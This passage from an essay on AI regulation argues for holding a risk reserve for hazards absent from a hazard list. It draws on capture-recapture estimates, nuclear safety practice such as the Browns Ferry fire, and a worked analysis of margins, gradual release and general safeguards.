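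A regulator could roughly estimate how many hazards remain undiscovered by asking two teams to list hazards independently. Suppose one team finds 20 and the other finds 15, with 12 on both lists, for a total of 23 different hazards. If every hazard is equally easy to find, the estimated number of hazards is 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25, which leaves about 2 undiscovered. Teams that have read the same papers will have more hazards in common than independent teams would, which makes the estimate too low. The method also doesn't estimate how much risk each hazard carries, and one of the 2 undiscovered hazards could carry more than the other 24 combined.

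These methods could support the case for a reserve above zero, but I don't expect any of them to settle whether it should be 1 unit or 3.

### How nuclear engineers treat an incomplete list

Nuclear engineers have worked with incomplete lists of hazards for half a century, mostly without a numerical reserve for the hazards the lists omit. In 1978 a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the Reactor Safety Study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and concluded that no set of fault trees and event trees can be mathematically complete.

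The commission's guidance on uncertainty, NUREG-1855, distinguishes risks that analysts know about but left out of the model from risks nobody has identified. For a known omission, analysts can calculate an upper bound on its risk and check whether it would change the decision. For unidentified risks, the commission relies on safety margins, several independent layers of protection, and monitoring of plant performance.

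Fires at nuclear plants show how large an omission from a hazard list can be. In March 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to cable insulation. The fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment. The Reactor Safety Study, which was then nearly finished, contained little analysis of fires, but later analyses found that at some plants they contributed about as much risk as equipment failures. If a list of AI hazards omitted one that contributed as much risk as all the listed hazards combined, the true total would be twice the estimate, and a reserve of a fifth would be far too small.

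### Objections to a reserve

The size of the reserve for unlisted hazards is largely arbitrary, but a regulator that reserves nothing has also chosen a figure, zero, which almost nobody believes is right. Aviation regulators accepted an arbitrary number when they assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft. Under the same cost formula as before, a reserve of 1 unit out of 10 raises the cost of safeguards by 11%, and a reserve of 3 raises it by 43%. A developer could reasonably object to paying the difference without better evidence.

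Also, nobody can verify that the unlisted risk is below 2 units. Spacecraft engineers hold back part of their mass budget for parts they can't yet itemise, but they can weigh the finished spacecraft. An AI regulator can only check the reserve against hazards that people later find. If those add up to 4 units within three years, the reserve was too small. If nobody finds any, the reserve may have been large enough, or nobody may have looked properly. The regulator would therefore also have to audit the search for hazards.

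A reserve could encourage developers to look for new hazards by giving them some time before they have to cut other risks. Without one, a developer that is at its limit has to make those cuts as soon as it reports a new hazard, which is a reason not to look. The incentive is weaker if the developer knows that the regulator will soon lower its caps to refill the reserve.

Developers may also try to use the reserve for known risks. Suppose a developer's cyber risk rises from 3 to 4 units, and the developer describes attacks by AI agents on other AI agents as a new hazard. A regulator could prevent this by publishing its list of scenarios when it sets the limit. Any scenario that fits an existing domain would count towards that domain's cap, and the developer could draw on the reserve only after an independent reviewer had confirmed that the hazard was new. Otherwise the reserve would become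 an extra allowance for whichever domain had reached its cap.

### Wider margins and general safeguards

A regulator would need both a reserve to cover unlisted hazards and a safety margin to absorb errors in the estimates. If it skipped the reserve and instead widened the margin, so that developers had to keep every estimated risk a fifth below its share of the 10 units, the listed risks would add up to 8, just as they do with a reserve of 2. But if the true listed risks were 25% higher than estimated, they would add up to 10, and the blackout risk would bring the total to 11.6. With a reserve of 2 and a margin of a fifth on the remaining 8, the estimated listed risks would be 6.4, the true ones 8, and the total with the blackout risk 9.6.

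Another approach is to spend more on safeguards that work whatever the hazard. Launch operators can keep people out of the area that a rocket has enough energy to reach, or abort a flight that leaves its safety limits. Neither measure requires them to know in advance why the rocket will fail. For AI, the closest equivalents are probably restrictions on what a model can access, monitoring, gradual release, and the ability to withdraw a model quickly. These also reduce listed risks, so the money isn't wasted if no unlisted hazard exists.

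Gradual release gives limited protection against unknown hazards. Suppose such a hazard causes one serious incident per million users per month, and a developer first releases its model to 500,000 people. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 39% in the first month and about 78% over three months. A developer that waited only a month before expanding to 50 million users would probably miss the hazard, and there would then be about 50 incidents a month. Gradual release also does little against a hazard whose first incident is a catastrophe, and a developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights.

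A regulator can test general safeguards by treating a listed hazard as if it were unknown. One team would design the monitoring and access restrictions without any information about chemical weapons, for example, and another would check whether those safeguards stopped attempts to get help with such weapons. If the safeguards worked in most such tests, the regulator could justify a smaller reserve, at least for unknown hazards that resemble the known ones.
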